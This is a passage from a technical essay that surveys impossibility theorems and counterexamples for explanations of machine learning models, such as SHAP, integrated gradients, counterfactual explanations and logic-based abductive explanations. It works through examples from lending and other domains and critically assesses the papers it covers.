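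Each way to avoid this conflict has a drawback. A method can drop Coherence, as the simple explanations of the antelope and the crow do, or drop Success and leave some instances unexplained. It can also drop Irreducibility and keep only explanations that conflict with no other valid one, but then the antelope's explanation includes 14 of its 16 features, among them that it isn't venomous and has a tail. Amgoud and colleagues also propose fitting a decision tree that agrees with the model on the whole sample and explaining the tree. The resulting explanations are coherent and quick to compute, but many trees agree with the model on the sample and differ elsewhere, so the guarantee applies to the chosen tree and may not hold for the model.

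More data doesn't remove the tension, because Irreducibility also conflicts with Monotonicity, which here means that an explanation remains valid when the sample grows. A feature that looks unnecessary in 100 records may prove necessary when the 101st is added, and anyone given the shorter explanation without that feature will have been misled.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, similarly analysed explanations of how a prediction could have been different. They found seven incompatible sets among nine axioms for methods that can examine every input. One conflict arises if an explanation must consist of values the instance has, and replacing all of those values must change the prediction whatever the new values are. Some instances then have no explanation. In their example, a classifier suggests an outing based on the temperature and a friend's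 favourite activity. On a freezing day, it recommends the cinema to a friend who likes reading. It would recommend the beach on a hot day, so the temperature is a contrastive explanation. But it would still recommend the cinema on a mild day, and changing the activity or both features is not guaranteed to alter the result either. Contrastive explanations always exist because they require only that some change would alter the prediction.

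Another conflict arises if one wants, for equal treatment, to give the same explanation to everyone who gets the same decision. Amgoud and Cooper proved that this is impossible if each person's explanation must also be non-empty and consist of her own feature values. In the table, for example, the lender approves one applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor, and another with a low income, high debt and a guarantor. The two have no feature value in common, so no reason can be true of both.

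## Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Amgoud and Cooper's conflicts are between properties that an explanation should have. Even when feature attribution scores satisfy their axioms, a person may be unable to work out from the scores how the model behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Someone who uses these methods' scores to infer what a model does near an instance may do no better than random guessing.

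### A user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a lender's model rates an applicant's credit, and she learns that her income has an attribution of +2. She wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her rating. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, each a set of models. The null hypothesis contains the models whose output falls as income rises from its current level, and the alternative contains those whose output rises. The applicant sees the attributions but not the model, so she needs a rule for turning attributions into an answer. She might answer "rises" whenever income's attribution is positive, but the theorem also covers rules that combine all the attributions or use randomness.

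Two numbers measure how good her rule is. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "rises", for whichever model in the alternative it handles worst. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly answers "falls", for whichever model in the null hypothesis it handles worst. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat this:

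specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the instance doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can compute, are rich enough. Second, the baseline must give some weight to inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The result applies to marginal SHAP but not to conditional SHAP.

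### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

One proves the theorem by keeping a model fixed near the instance and changing it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value. A single-feature model is enough to illustrate the method.

Let income x be spread evenly between 0 and 10, and let the applicant's income be 5. She is interested in incomes between 4 and 6. In that range, one model outputs x − 5, which rises with income, and another outputs 5 − x, which falls. Let b(x) be zero between 4 and 6 and equal to the distance from that range elsewhere, so that b(3) = b(7) = 1. The average of b(x) over all incomes is 1.6. Subtracting c × b(x) from either model changes nothing between 4 and 6 but lowers the model's average output by 1.6c. Both models still output 0 for the applicant. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the model's output for her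 minus its average output, which is 1.6c for both models.

| Model | Effect of slightly more income | c | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 5 − c·b(x) | output rises | 1.25 | +2 |
| 5 − x − c·b(x) | output falls | 1.25 | +2 |
| x − 5 − c·b(x) | output rises | −1.25 | −2 |
| 5 − x − c·b(x) | output falls | −1.25 | −2 |

An applicant who sees +2 can't tell the first two models apart. If her rule answers "rises" with probability p given +2, it is right about one model with probability p and about the other with probability 1 − p. The rule's sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which proves the theorem.

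With several features, one adds a separate bend for each. By linearity, the attributions of the bends add to those of the original model. SHAP and integrated gradients also attribute each bend only to the feature it depends on, so one can change every attribution independently. The proof needs this property in addition to linearity and completeness. For example, a method for two features could give one of them its slope and the other the rest of the total. This method would be linear and complete in the usual sense, but the user could read the first feature's slope directly from its attribution.

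### Recourse, spurious features and trained networks

The applicant's question is about recourse, the changes a person can make to get a better decision. In an earlier example, a feature had a positive score although any change to it would have lowered the output. Over a rich class of models, no way of interpreting the scores, however careful, avoids such mistakes.

The theorem also applies to a developer who suspects that an image classifier relies on a spurious feature, such as a watermark. The null hypothesis is that the output stays the same when the watermark changes a little, and the alternative is that it changes by at least a set amount. The developer can't conclude from an attribution of zero that the model is insensitive to the watermark, or from a large one that it is sensitive.

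Sensitivity and specificity here are worst cases over models, and training may never produce the worst models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each dataset, took 20 examples, and compared the answers suggested by the attributions with what the networks did when a feature changed. They reported the results as ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against 1 − specificity as the threshold for a "yes" varies. Random guessing lies on the diagonal. SHAP and integrated gradients often stayed close to it. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients at noisy copies of the instance) generally did better, as expected, because they depend on the model's behaviour near the instance. The experiment is small, but it shows that the failure doesn't require a specially constructed model.

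### What the theorem leaves open

Some users want to know the difference from the baseline. If the applicant asks how far her rating is above average, complete attributions add up to that number. The theorem concerns only what happens when she changes something.

Knowing more about the model can also help. A user who knows that the model is linear and knows the feature's mean can calculate the coefficient from a marginal SHAP score and predict the effect of any change to the feature. This fails if her value equals the mean, because the score is then zero whatever the coefficient.

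The most practical alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task concretely, and find that repeated evaluations can then outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of income, then evaluating the model at incomes spaced h apart gives the output at every income in between to within Lh/2. This takes little computation for one feature, but trying every combination of ten values for ten features takes ten billion evaluations, so users have to know roughly which changes matter to them. An applicant usually can't run the lender's model, but the lender can run it for her.

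Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied how restricted a class of models has to be for explanations to be informative. They start with the models a user considers possible, keep those that make the known prediction, and then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step lowers the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is accurate but rules out no further models, so it isn't informative.

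The results of Bilodeau and colleagues weaken the case for gradients. If the model is linear, its gradient and one prediction identify it completely. If it may deviate even slightly from linear, the gradient is uninformative, because altering the function in a tiny region around the instance can change the slope there. The same argument covers the class of all differentiable functions. Gradients probably did well in the experiments because the networks were fairly smooth over the changes they tried. SHAP is likewise uninformative over the class of all decision trees, but informative over shallow trees.

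This definition of "informative" is lenient, since any reduction in complexity counts. It is also strange because it concerns the model as a whole, so a gradient can be uninformative in this sense and still correctly describe the effect of a very small change. The proposed remedies still seem right. A developer can disclose a limit on how sharply the model varies, or attest that the explanation holds throughout a region around the instance.

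### Slopes and totals

Gradients describe how a model's output responds to small changes in the input, while complete methods account for the size of the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that no method with one score per feature can do both in general for piecewise linear models, which include ReLU networks. They formalize the first property as weak dependence on the input, which means that the scores stay the same throughout any region where the model is a single linear function. Their version of completeness is looser than the usual one because it requires only a fixed formula that recovers the output from the scores and the input, and the scores don't have to add up to the output.

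A linear function of D features has D weights and one constant, so specifying it takes D + 1 numbers. Under weak dependence, the whole region shares one list of D scores. By completeness, that list has to determine the output at every point in the region, and therefore all D + 1 numbers, but no continuous encoding can represent D + 1 numbers with only D. A baseline in a different region doesn't help, because the difference in output then depends on 2D weights and the difference between two constants. That makes 2D + 1 numbers, while the two lists contain only 2D scores.

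Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Instance | Local slopes | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

At all three instances, the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Integrated gradients ranks x₂ higher at the first, ties them at the second and ranks x₁ higher at the third, because it also counts the slopes along the path from the baseline. These rankings are correct for the whole path but misleading for anyone who wants to know which feature to change now.

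Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by also scoring the constants inside the network, which they call biases. In a ReLU network, the output equals the sum of all inputs and biases, each multiplied by the output's slope with respect to it. At x = 2, the earlier network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 1 and has zero slope in x, so their method gives x a score of 0 and credits the whole output to the constant outside the ReLU. The scores add up exactly to the output, but a score for an internal constant won't mean much to an applicant. The method also violates implementation invariance, since x − ReLU(x − 1) computes the same function but the credit goes to the constant inside the ReLU.

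### Useful advice can't always vary smoothly

Another impossibility result applies to every attribution method, whether or not it is complete or linear. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) read an attribution as a direction in which to change the input. They call a method recourse sensitive if its attribution points towards a change that achieves the improvement a user wants whenever such a change is within her means. They call it robust if it is continuous, so that a tiny difference between two users never causes a jump in the explanation. They proved that for any reasonable measure of what the user wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

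Even the model f(x) = x² shows the problem. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

- If x is below −3/4, only moving left achieves this, so the attribution has to be negative.
- If x is above 3/4, only moving right achieves it, so the attribution has to be positive.
- In between, both directions work, so the attribution may have either sign but can't be zero.

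A continuous attribution that starts negative and ends positive must equal zero somewhere in between, where zero isn't allowed. SmoothGrad, for example, is continuous and gives 2x here, so at x = 0 it gives no direction, although either direction would work.

Their more practical example came from the third author's failed attempts to upload a photograph for a Dutch railway card. A model accepts a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. Darkening the background would have been enough to get one rejected picture accepted, but every method they tried gave all the pixels equal values: very small and negative for SHAP, large and positive for one version of LIME, and zero for the others. Such values don't show the user how to get the picture accepted, because brightening or darkening every pixel equally leaves the contrast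 unchanged.

SHAP and integrated gradients were not designed to give directions for change, so failing this test is not a strong criticism of them. The theorem matters more for counterfactual explanations, which do give directions. They are always recourse sensitive, so they can't always be continuous. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, the nearest way out changes abruptly at the centre. Such points may be rare, but nearly identical people on either side of one get opposite advice.

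Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse. That seems the right priority, since similar people may then get very different advice, but the advice still works for each of them. The two properties are compatible if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The nearest acceptable input is then unique and moves continuously as the original input changes. Rules that offer alternative routes to approval, such as low debt or a guarantor, generally fail this condition. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people the set of all directions that would work, which could change gradually even where a single recommendation must change abruptly.

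### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The theorems so far concern explanations of one model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider retraining the same kind of model on correlated features. They rank features by global importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP scores over a dataset, and define three properties of a ranking.

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
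- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, without ties.

"Complete" has nothing to do with the completeness axiom here, so this section will call such a ranking decisive.

The theorem assumes that the class of models has what the paper calls the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and decisive at once. Suppose one model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A decisive ranking must put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to the second model if income is on top, and to the first model if the debt ratio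 is on top.

Under these definitions, faithfulness and stability conflict even without decisiveness. Faithfulness to the first model requires ranking income above the debt ratio, and faithfulness to the second requires the reverse, so no fixed ranking satisfies both, even if it leaves other pairs undecided. Decisiveness matters only if faithfulness is weakened to allow ties but not wrong orderings. Caraker and colleagues rely on this weaker definition when they propose ties as a way to avoid the conflict.

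The proof is so short because the result follows almost directly from the Rashomon property, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. If two features play the same role in the data, and a randomised training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to be ranked higher. But in data from Lending Club, a loan company, three groups of features were correlated and none of the rankings was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Randomness in training is also necessary. When Caraker and colleagues turned off random sampling in XGBoost, a popular program for building tree ensembles, 50 training runs gave identical rankings.

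They also misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that having both can make a method uninformative about the model's behaviour near an input.

### Which results need more than the Rashomon property

The paper contains 305 theorems checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The core theorem needs only the Rashomon property and uses none of the paper's 16 axioms, but many of the numerical results depend on them. For gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, Caraker and colleagues derive that the dominant feature in a group with correlation ρ gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others. This result assumes particular formulas for how often the trees split on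 each feature, and that importance is proportional to the number of splits.

Lean confirms that the ratio follows from these axioms, but not that real models satisfy them. At a correlation of 0.95, the formula predicts that the dominant feature has about ten times as many splits as the others. In the paper's simulations, it had between 1.3 and 2.6 times as many, depending on tree depth. The paper advises treating the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, which overstates their accuracy at this correlation.

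### How often rankings flip, and whether averaging helps

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The reversed pair may be far down the ranking, so the survey didn't measure the share of datasets in which the "most important feature" changes, although their introduction describes the result that way.

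They also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair that flips only slightly more than 10% of the time. But 68% could also be too high, because they calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% threshold by luck. If 20 such pairs were independent, the chance that at least one crossed it would be 79%. This may partly explain why 93% of the datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. Instability is clearly common, but the survey doesn't establish how often it affects a ranking that anybody would use.

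Their proposed solution, DASH, trains many models, averages each feature's importance over them and reports a tie where the averages can't be told apart. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, two single models ranked 18.7% of the feature pairs within a group differently, while two averages over 25 models did so for 3.7%. The improvement didn't come from ties, because the averages ranked every pair. Two independent averages should disagree about the order of perfectly interchangeable features half the time, however many models each includes. So the sample had presumably favoured some features slightly, and averaging revealed which, but a new sample might favour others. Averaging can also take many models. In a breast cancer dataset, the ranking of cell nucleus perimeter and area still flipped 29.8% of the time with averages over 25 models.

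In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of the rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging over the models gave each applicant a single main reason. However, the lender would have used only one of those models, and the averaged reason may not be the main reason for that model's output. A ranking over many models suits a researcher who wants to know which features generally predict default. A rejected applicant wants to know why a particular model rejected her, so an explanation of that model alone may be more accurate for her, even if another model would have given a different reason.

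## Cases where Shapley scores and logical relevance disagree

SHAP scores and abductive explanations can both describe the same prediction, so one can check whether they agree about which features mattered. Since 2023, João Marques-Silva and several co-authors have published models for which the two disagree, and concluded that SHAP scores can mislead people who rely on them.

### A feature that settles the output and scores zero

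*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the smallest example. The model has two features that can each be 0 or 1, and the instance is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, but fixing x₂ at 1 does not, because the output could also be 3/2. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1}, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

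To compute the SHAP scores, Létoffé and colleagues assume that the features are independent and that each feature's two values are equally likely. The expected output is 3/4 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only x₁ fixed, 5/4 with only x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Each of the two orders of fixing the features has a weight of 1/2.

| Feature | Adds if fixed first | Adds if fixed second | Score |
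|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 1/8 − 1/8 = 0 |
| 2 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/4 + 0 = 1/4 |

Fixing x₁ to 1 brings the expected output to 1 whether x₂ is fixed before or after it. This raises the expected output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so feature 1 has a Shapley score of zero. Feature 2 gets all the credit, although it doesn't affect the output when x₁ is 1.

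Marques-Silva and colleagues generalise the example by replacing −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. Feature 1 still scores 0, and feature 2 scores α. Changing only the outputs for x₁ = 0 can therefore make feature 2 look arbitrarily important. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives the general reason: once a set of features guarantees the prediction, adding another feature leaves the expected output unchanged, so all the contributions in a SHAP score come from sets that do not guarantee the prediction.

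The two features are independent, so marginal and conditional value functions give the same scores. A fixed baseline doesn't remove the problem either. With the baseline (0, 0), feature 1 scores 1/2 and feature 2 scores 1.

### Classifiers and continuous models

Some of the earlier counterexamples were easier to dismiss. One from *Explainability is NOT a Game* has three features and the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. Setting the first feature to 1 guarantees class 1, yet that feature's Shapley score is 0, while the other two score 0.083 and −0.5. This calculation averages the class labels as if they were quantities, which makes no sense if they stand for four diseases, for example. Scoring the features on the probability of class 1 instead would give the first feature a positive score, because setting it to 1 raises that probability to its maximum.

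This objection doesn't apply to classifiers with yes-or-no outputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) is one of several papers that give examples of such classifiers where an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one. In these classifiers, a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself can't score zero, for the reason just given, so the complete reversal in the two-feature model requires more than two output values.

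Marques-Silva and colleagues also built a regression model with two continuous features, each ranging from −1/2 to 3/2. The output is x₁ if x₁ ≥ 1/2. Otherwise, it is x₂ + 1 if x₂ ≥ 1/2 and x₂ − 2 if x₂ < 1/2. For the instance (1, 1), fixing x₁ again guarantees the output, but the Shapley score is 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂.

That model's output jumps at 1/2, so in a 2026 overview Létoffé and colleagues describe one that is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Its features range from 0 to 2. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1 but depends on x₂ elsewhere. At (1, 1), x₁ has a Shapley score of 0 and x₂ has a score of α, a number the designer chooses. The overview also cites work that finds the same flaws in differentiable models.

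Continuity exposes a weakness in the logical criterion too. Suppose α is 1/4 and x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9. Changing x₂ can now lower the output from 0.9 to 0.2, so feature 2 is relevant. It was irrelevant before only because x₁ was exactly 1. Its SHAP score rises modestly, from 0.25 to about 0.34. This describes the model's behaviour in this region better than a switch from irrelevant to relevant.

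### What "misleading" means

In these papers, a score is misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or non-zero for an irrelevant one. This definition makes logical relevance the standard, so any score that measures something else counts as misleading wherever it disagrees with relevance.

The lender's rule shows how strict the logical standard is. The rejected applicant has a high income, high debt and no guarantor, and her income is irrelevant to the decision. If each feature is an independent fair coin flip, the SHAP scores for approval are +1/12 for her income, −7/24 for her debt and −5/12 for the missing guarantor. They add up to −5/8, the difference between rejection and the average approval rate of 5/8. The income score is positive because a high income improved her chances, though not by enough. By the logical standard this score is misleading, but it seems likely to mislead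 her only if she takes every non-zero score for a reason she was rejected.

SHAP scores describe how a prediction differs from the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the conditional version as a natural measure of predictive importance. In the two-feature model, someone who learns that x₂ = 1 before learning x₁ should expect a higher output. The score of 1/4 averages this increase with the zero effect of learning x₂ after x₁.

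Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate the objection that Shapley scores and logical relevance aren't comparable. They answer that an irrelevant feature ought to have no importance, because once the features in any abductive explanation are fixed, no value of the irrelevant feature can change the prediction. They also prove that the smallest changes that alter a prediction never involve an irrelevant feature. This isn't independent support for their answer, because these sets of changes are contrastive explanations, and the hitting-set theorem already implies that contrastive explanations contain only relevant features. The result does show that relevance matters to someone who wants to change a prediction or keep it from changing.

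No published defence of SHAP seems to address these counterexamples directly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) accepts that SHAP can assign importance misleadingly for some models. In the nearest thing to a reply, which Létoffé and colleagues quote in their overview, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to its extensive use and to discoveries reported in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues respond that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and that researchers ought to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. They are right about popularity, but models built to produce bad scores don't show that any particular published conclusion is wrong.

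The zero for feature 1 is a more serious problem than the score for feature 2. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never adds anything scores zero. The converse doesn't follow, but according to Létoffé and colleagues, Štrumbelj and Kononenko took a score of zero to mean no contribution. In the two-feature model, x₁ has a score of zero, but changing it from 1 to 0 raises the output to 3/2. An analyst who discarded features with low scores would discard the only one whose value determines the output. Even people who accept SHAP's comparison with the average need to know that a zero can result from large contributions of opposite sign cancelling out.

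Whether the non-zero score for an irrelevant feature does harm depends on how people use it. It would mislead someone who changed x₂ in the hope of changing the output. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) has a related example in which no feature is irrelevant. The model is x₁ − x₂², and a person has x₂ = 4, so raising x₂ slightly would lower her output. Yet the sign of her score for x₂ depends on the population. If x₂ is spread evenly from 2 to 5, the average of x₂² is 13 and her score is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and her score is 28 − 16 = +12.

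### Giving credit for completing a guarantee

Létoffé and colleagues argue that the value function causes the disagreement, not Shapley's formula. They propose a value function that is 1 if fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For a yes-or-no model, this means judging each set by the worst case over the features outside it instead of by the average.

The corrected score comes from the study of voting power. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik assigned a value of 1 to coalitions that can win a vote and 0 to those that can't. A voter is critical to a coalition that wins with her and loses without her. Similarly, a feature is critical to a set of features if fixing the whole set guarantees the prediction but fixing the set without that feature doesn't. If features are fixed one at a time, a feature's corrected score is the share of all possible orders in which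 the prediction is first guaranteed when that feature is fixed.

In the two-feature model, feature 1 always completes the guarantee, so the corrected scores are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. For the rejected applicant, income scores 0 and the other two features score 1/2 each. For the applicant with all three advantages, the guarantor scores 2/3, and income and debt score 1/6 each. Her scores match those from the all-zero baseline because "no" is the worst case for every feature in her application.

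A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. If a set of fixed features guarantees the prediction only once feature i is added, the enlarged set must contain an abductive explanation that includes i, since otherwise the original set would already have guaranteed the prediction. An irrelevant feature belongs to no abductive explanation, so adding it never creates a guarantee and its score is zero. A relevant feature belongs to at least one, and adding it creates a guarantee in every order that begins with the other members of that explanation, followed by the feature itself, so its score is positive.

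Létoffé and colleagues also prove that contrastive explanations lead to the same scores. Here, a set has value 1 if changing its features can alter the prediction, which happens exactly when the features outside it don't guarantee the prediction. Suppose feature i completes the guarantee in some order. In the reverse order, changing only the features before i can't alter the prediction, but changing i as well can. Each order has one reverse, so every feature gets credit equally often under both rules.

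Unlike SHAP scores, corrected scores also work for classes that aren't numbers, and they stay the same if the outputs that differ from the prediction change, as long as none becomes equal to it. But corrected scores always add up to 1, whatever the size of the output, and are never negative. So the rejected applicant can't learn from them that her income counted in her favour, and the person with x₂ = 4 can't learn which way to move.

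Numerical outputs also require choosing a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues set it at 0.5 for the two-feature model, but their example fails at that value. The output 3/2 is within 0.5 of 1, so fixing x₂ also guarantees the prediction, and both features get a corrected score of 1/2. With any smaller tolerance, the scores are 1 and 0. The 2026 overview avoids the problem by requiring equal outputs. A user who gives up the average as a reference point may therefore have to choose a tolerance instead, and the scores can be just as sensitive to that choice.

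A milder repair keeps the averages but replaces every output with 1 if it matches the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. It only requires running the existing SHAP tool on a modified model. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six small decision trees from earlier counterexamples. The ordinary tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 instances, and the modified one never did. The repair still doesn't guarantee that irrelevant features score zero. The applicant's decision was already a yes-or-no output, so her income still gets a nonzero score despite being irrelevant.

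### Other scores built from explanations

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) scores features by combining abductive explanations, because a single explanation may give a user too little information and a list of all of them may be too long to understand. It proposes three scoring methods, two based on indices of voting power and one on a measure of causal strength. Each is the only method that satisfies its own set of axioms. In the paper's experiments, the scores also withstood the attacks that fool SHAP and LIME.

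Formal feature attribution is simpler. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) defines a feature's score as the share of all abductive explanations that contain it, and calls this an unbiased measure of influence. The score avoids an arbitrary choice of one explanation, but it gives long and short explanations equal weight. The applicant with all three advantages has the explanations {income, debt} and {guarantor}, so each feature scores one half.

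| Score | Income high | Debt low | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deegan-Packel index | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Corrected Shapley score | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The Deegan-Packel index divides the credit for each explanation equally among its features, then averages over the explanations. A feature's Banzhaf index is the share of sets of other features to which it is critical. All four methods give irrelevant features a score of zero, so we can't choose between them on relevance alone. Formal feature attribution doesn't show that the guarantor was sufficient alone but income was sufficient only with low debt, which most applicants would want to know.

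Marques-Silva and colleagues object that the alternatives aren't Shapley values, but this objection is weaker than it sounds because the Shapley additivity axiom is hard to interpret here. Adding two all-or-nothing games can give a set the value 2, which doesn't correspond to a guarantee of anything.

Three of the same researchers later found their value function too coarse. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) point out that two sets of features can both fail to guarantee a prediction even though one rules out many more of the inputs that would change it. Their new AxFi scores give a set credit for every contrastive explanation that shares a feature with it. The credit is proportional to the number of inputs that differ from the original in exactly that explanation's features and receive a different prediction.

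In their example, the contrastive explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and each feature's corrected Shapley score is 1/3. The three explanations account for one, four and two inputs respectively, so the AxFi scores based on the Shapley value are 5/6, 1/2 and 1 for features 1, 2 and 3, which ranks feature 3 first. However, these counts depend on how the data are encoded. The third feature can be 0, 1 or 2, and the model treats 0 and 1 identically. Merging those two values doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it ties features 1 and 3.

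### Comparing SHAP with nuSHAP

Any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features also reveals which features are relevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about database queries, notes that every such score is therefore hard to compute in general, because deciding relevance is hard even for very simple classifiers. For this reason, Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote a tool, nuSHAP, that estimates the corrected scores. It samples random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes the guarantee, using enough orders to keep the error below 0.0015 with probability at least 98.5%.

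To save time, nuSHAP also checks each guarantee only against a sample of inputs. Marques-Silva and colleagues write that nuSHAP is "guaranteed" not to mislead, but this holds only relative to the sample. Suppose the sample is the training data, and a column the model doesn't use always equals the applicant's income in that data. That column will appear to guarantee a prediction based on income, and the two columns will each get a score of 1/2.

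Their experiment compared how the two tools ranked features, with nuSHAP reusing the inputs that SHAP had sampled. They chose 50 random instances from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which takes the share of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, and so on up to the top five, and weights these shares by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. In the table, SHAP's ranking uses the absolute size of its scores, and the column for chance gives the average overlap between two random rankings.

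| Dataset (features) | Model | Mean overlap | Chance | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (14) | logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral (6) | logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris (4) | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 (6) | decision tree | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect-4 (42) | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
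| spambase (57) | nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf (44) | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 (166) | boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 (85) | boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna (180) | boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST (784) | convolutional network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The mean overlap between the two tools runs from zero on MNIST to 0.84 on iris and is well above chance on every tabular dataset. These numbers don't support the claim by Marques-Silva and colleagues that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. The five weights add up to only 31/32, so even identical rankings would score 0.97. This explains why the overlap never reaches 1, which they find surprising. For iris, which has four features, the limit is 0.94, and this is also the highest value they report there.

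The disagreement is still large, especially for models with many features. On connect-4, the overlap for single instances ranged from 0 to 0.77. nuSHAP was faster on most of the larger datasets and slower on the small ones, though its times may be understated because SHAP had already done the sampling.

The experiment has no independent measure of importance, so a low overlap doesn't show which ranking is wrong. SHAP counts as mistaken only if one already accepts nuSHAP's criterion. The results for corral and mux6, at least, don't depend much on the sampling. Each has only 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained nearly all of them, so nuSHAP's guarantees were almost exact. The mean overlaps of 0.50 and 0.69 for these two datasets suggest that the two definitions often rank features differently even in small models that nobody built as counterexamples.

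## The cost of guarantees: complexity proofs and measured run times

nuSHAP checks its guarantees against a sample of inputs because checking every possible input can take too long. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible inputs, and one with 300 has more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A solver doesn't try them one by one, and it often finds an answer quickly by reasoning about the model's structure. But for many kinds of model, computer scientists have proved that no method can be quick every time, on an assumption that nearly all of them accept.

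### What each explanation costs

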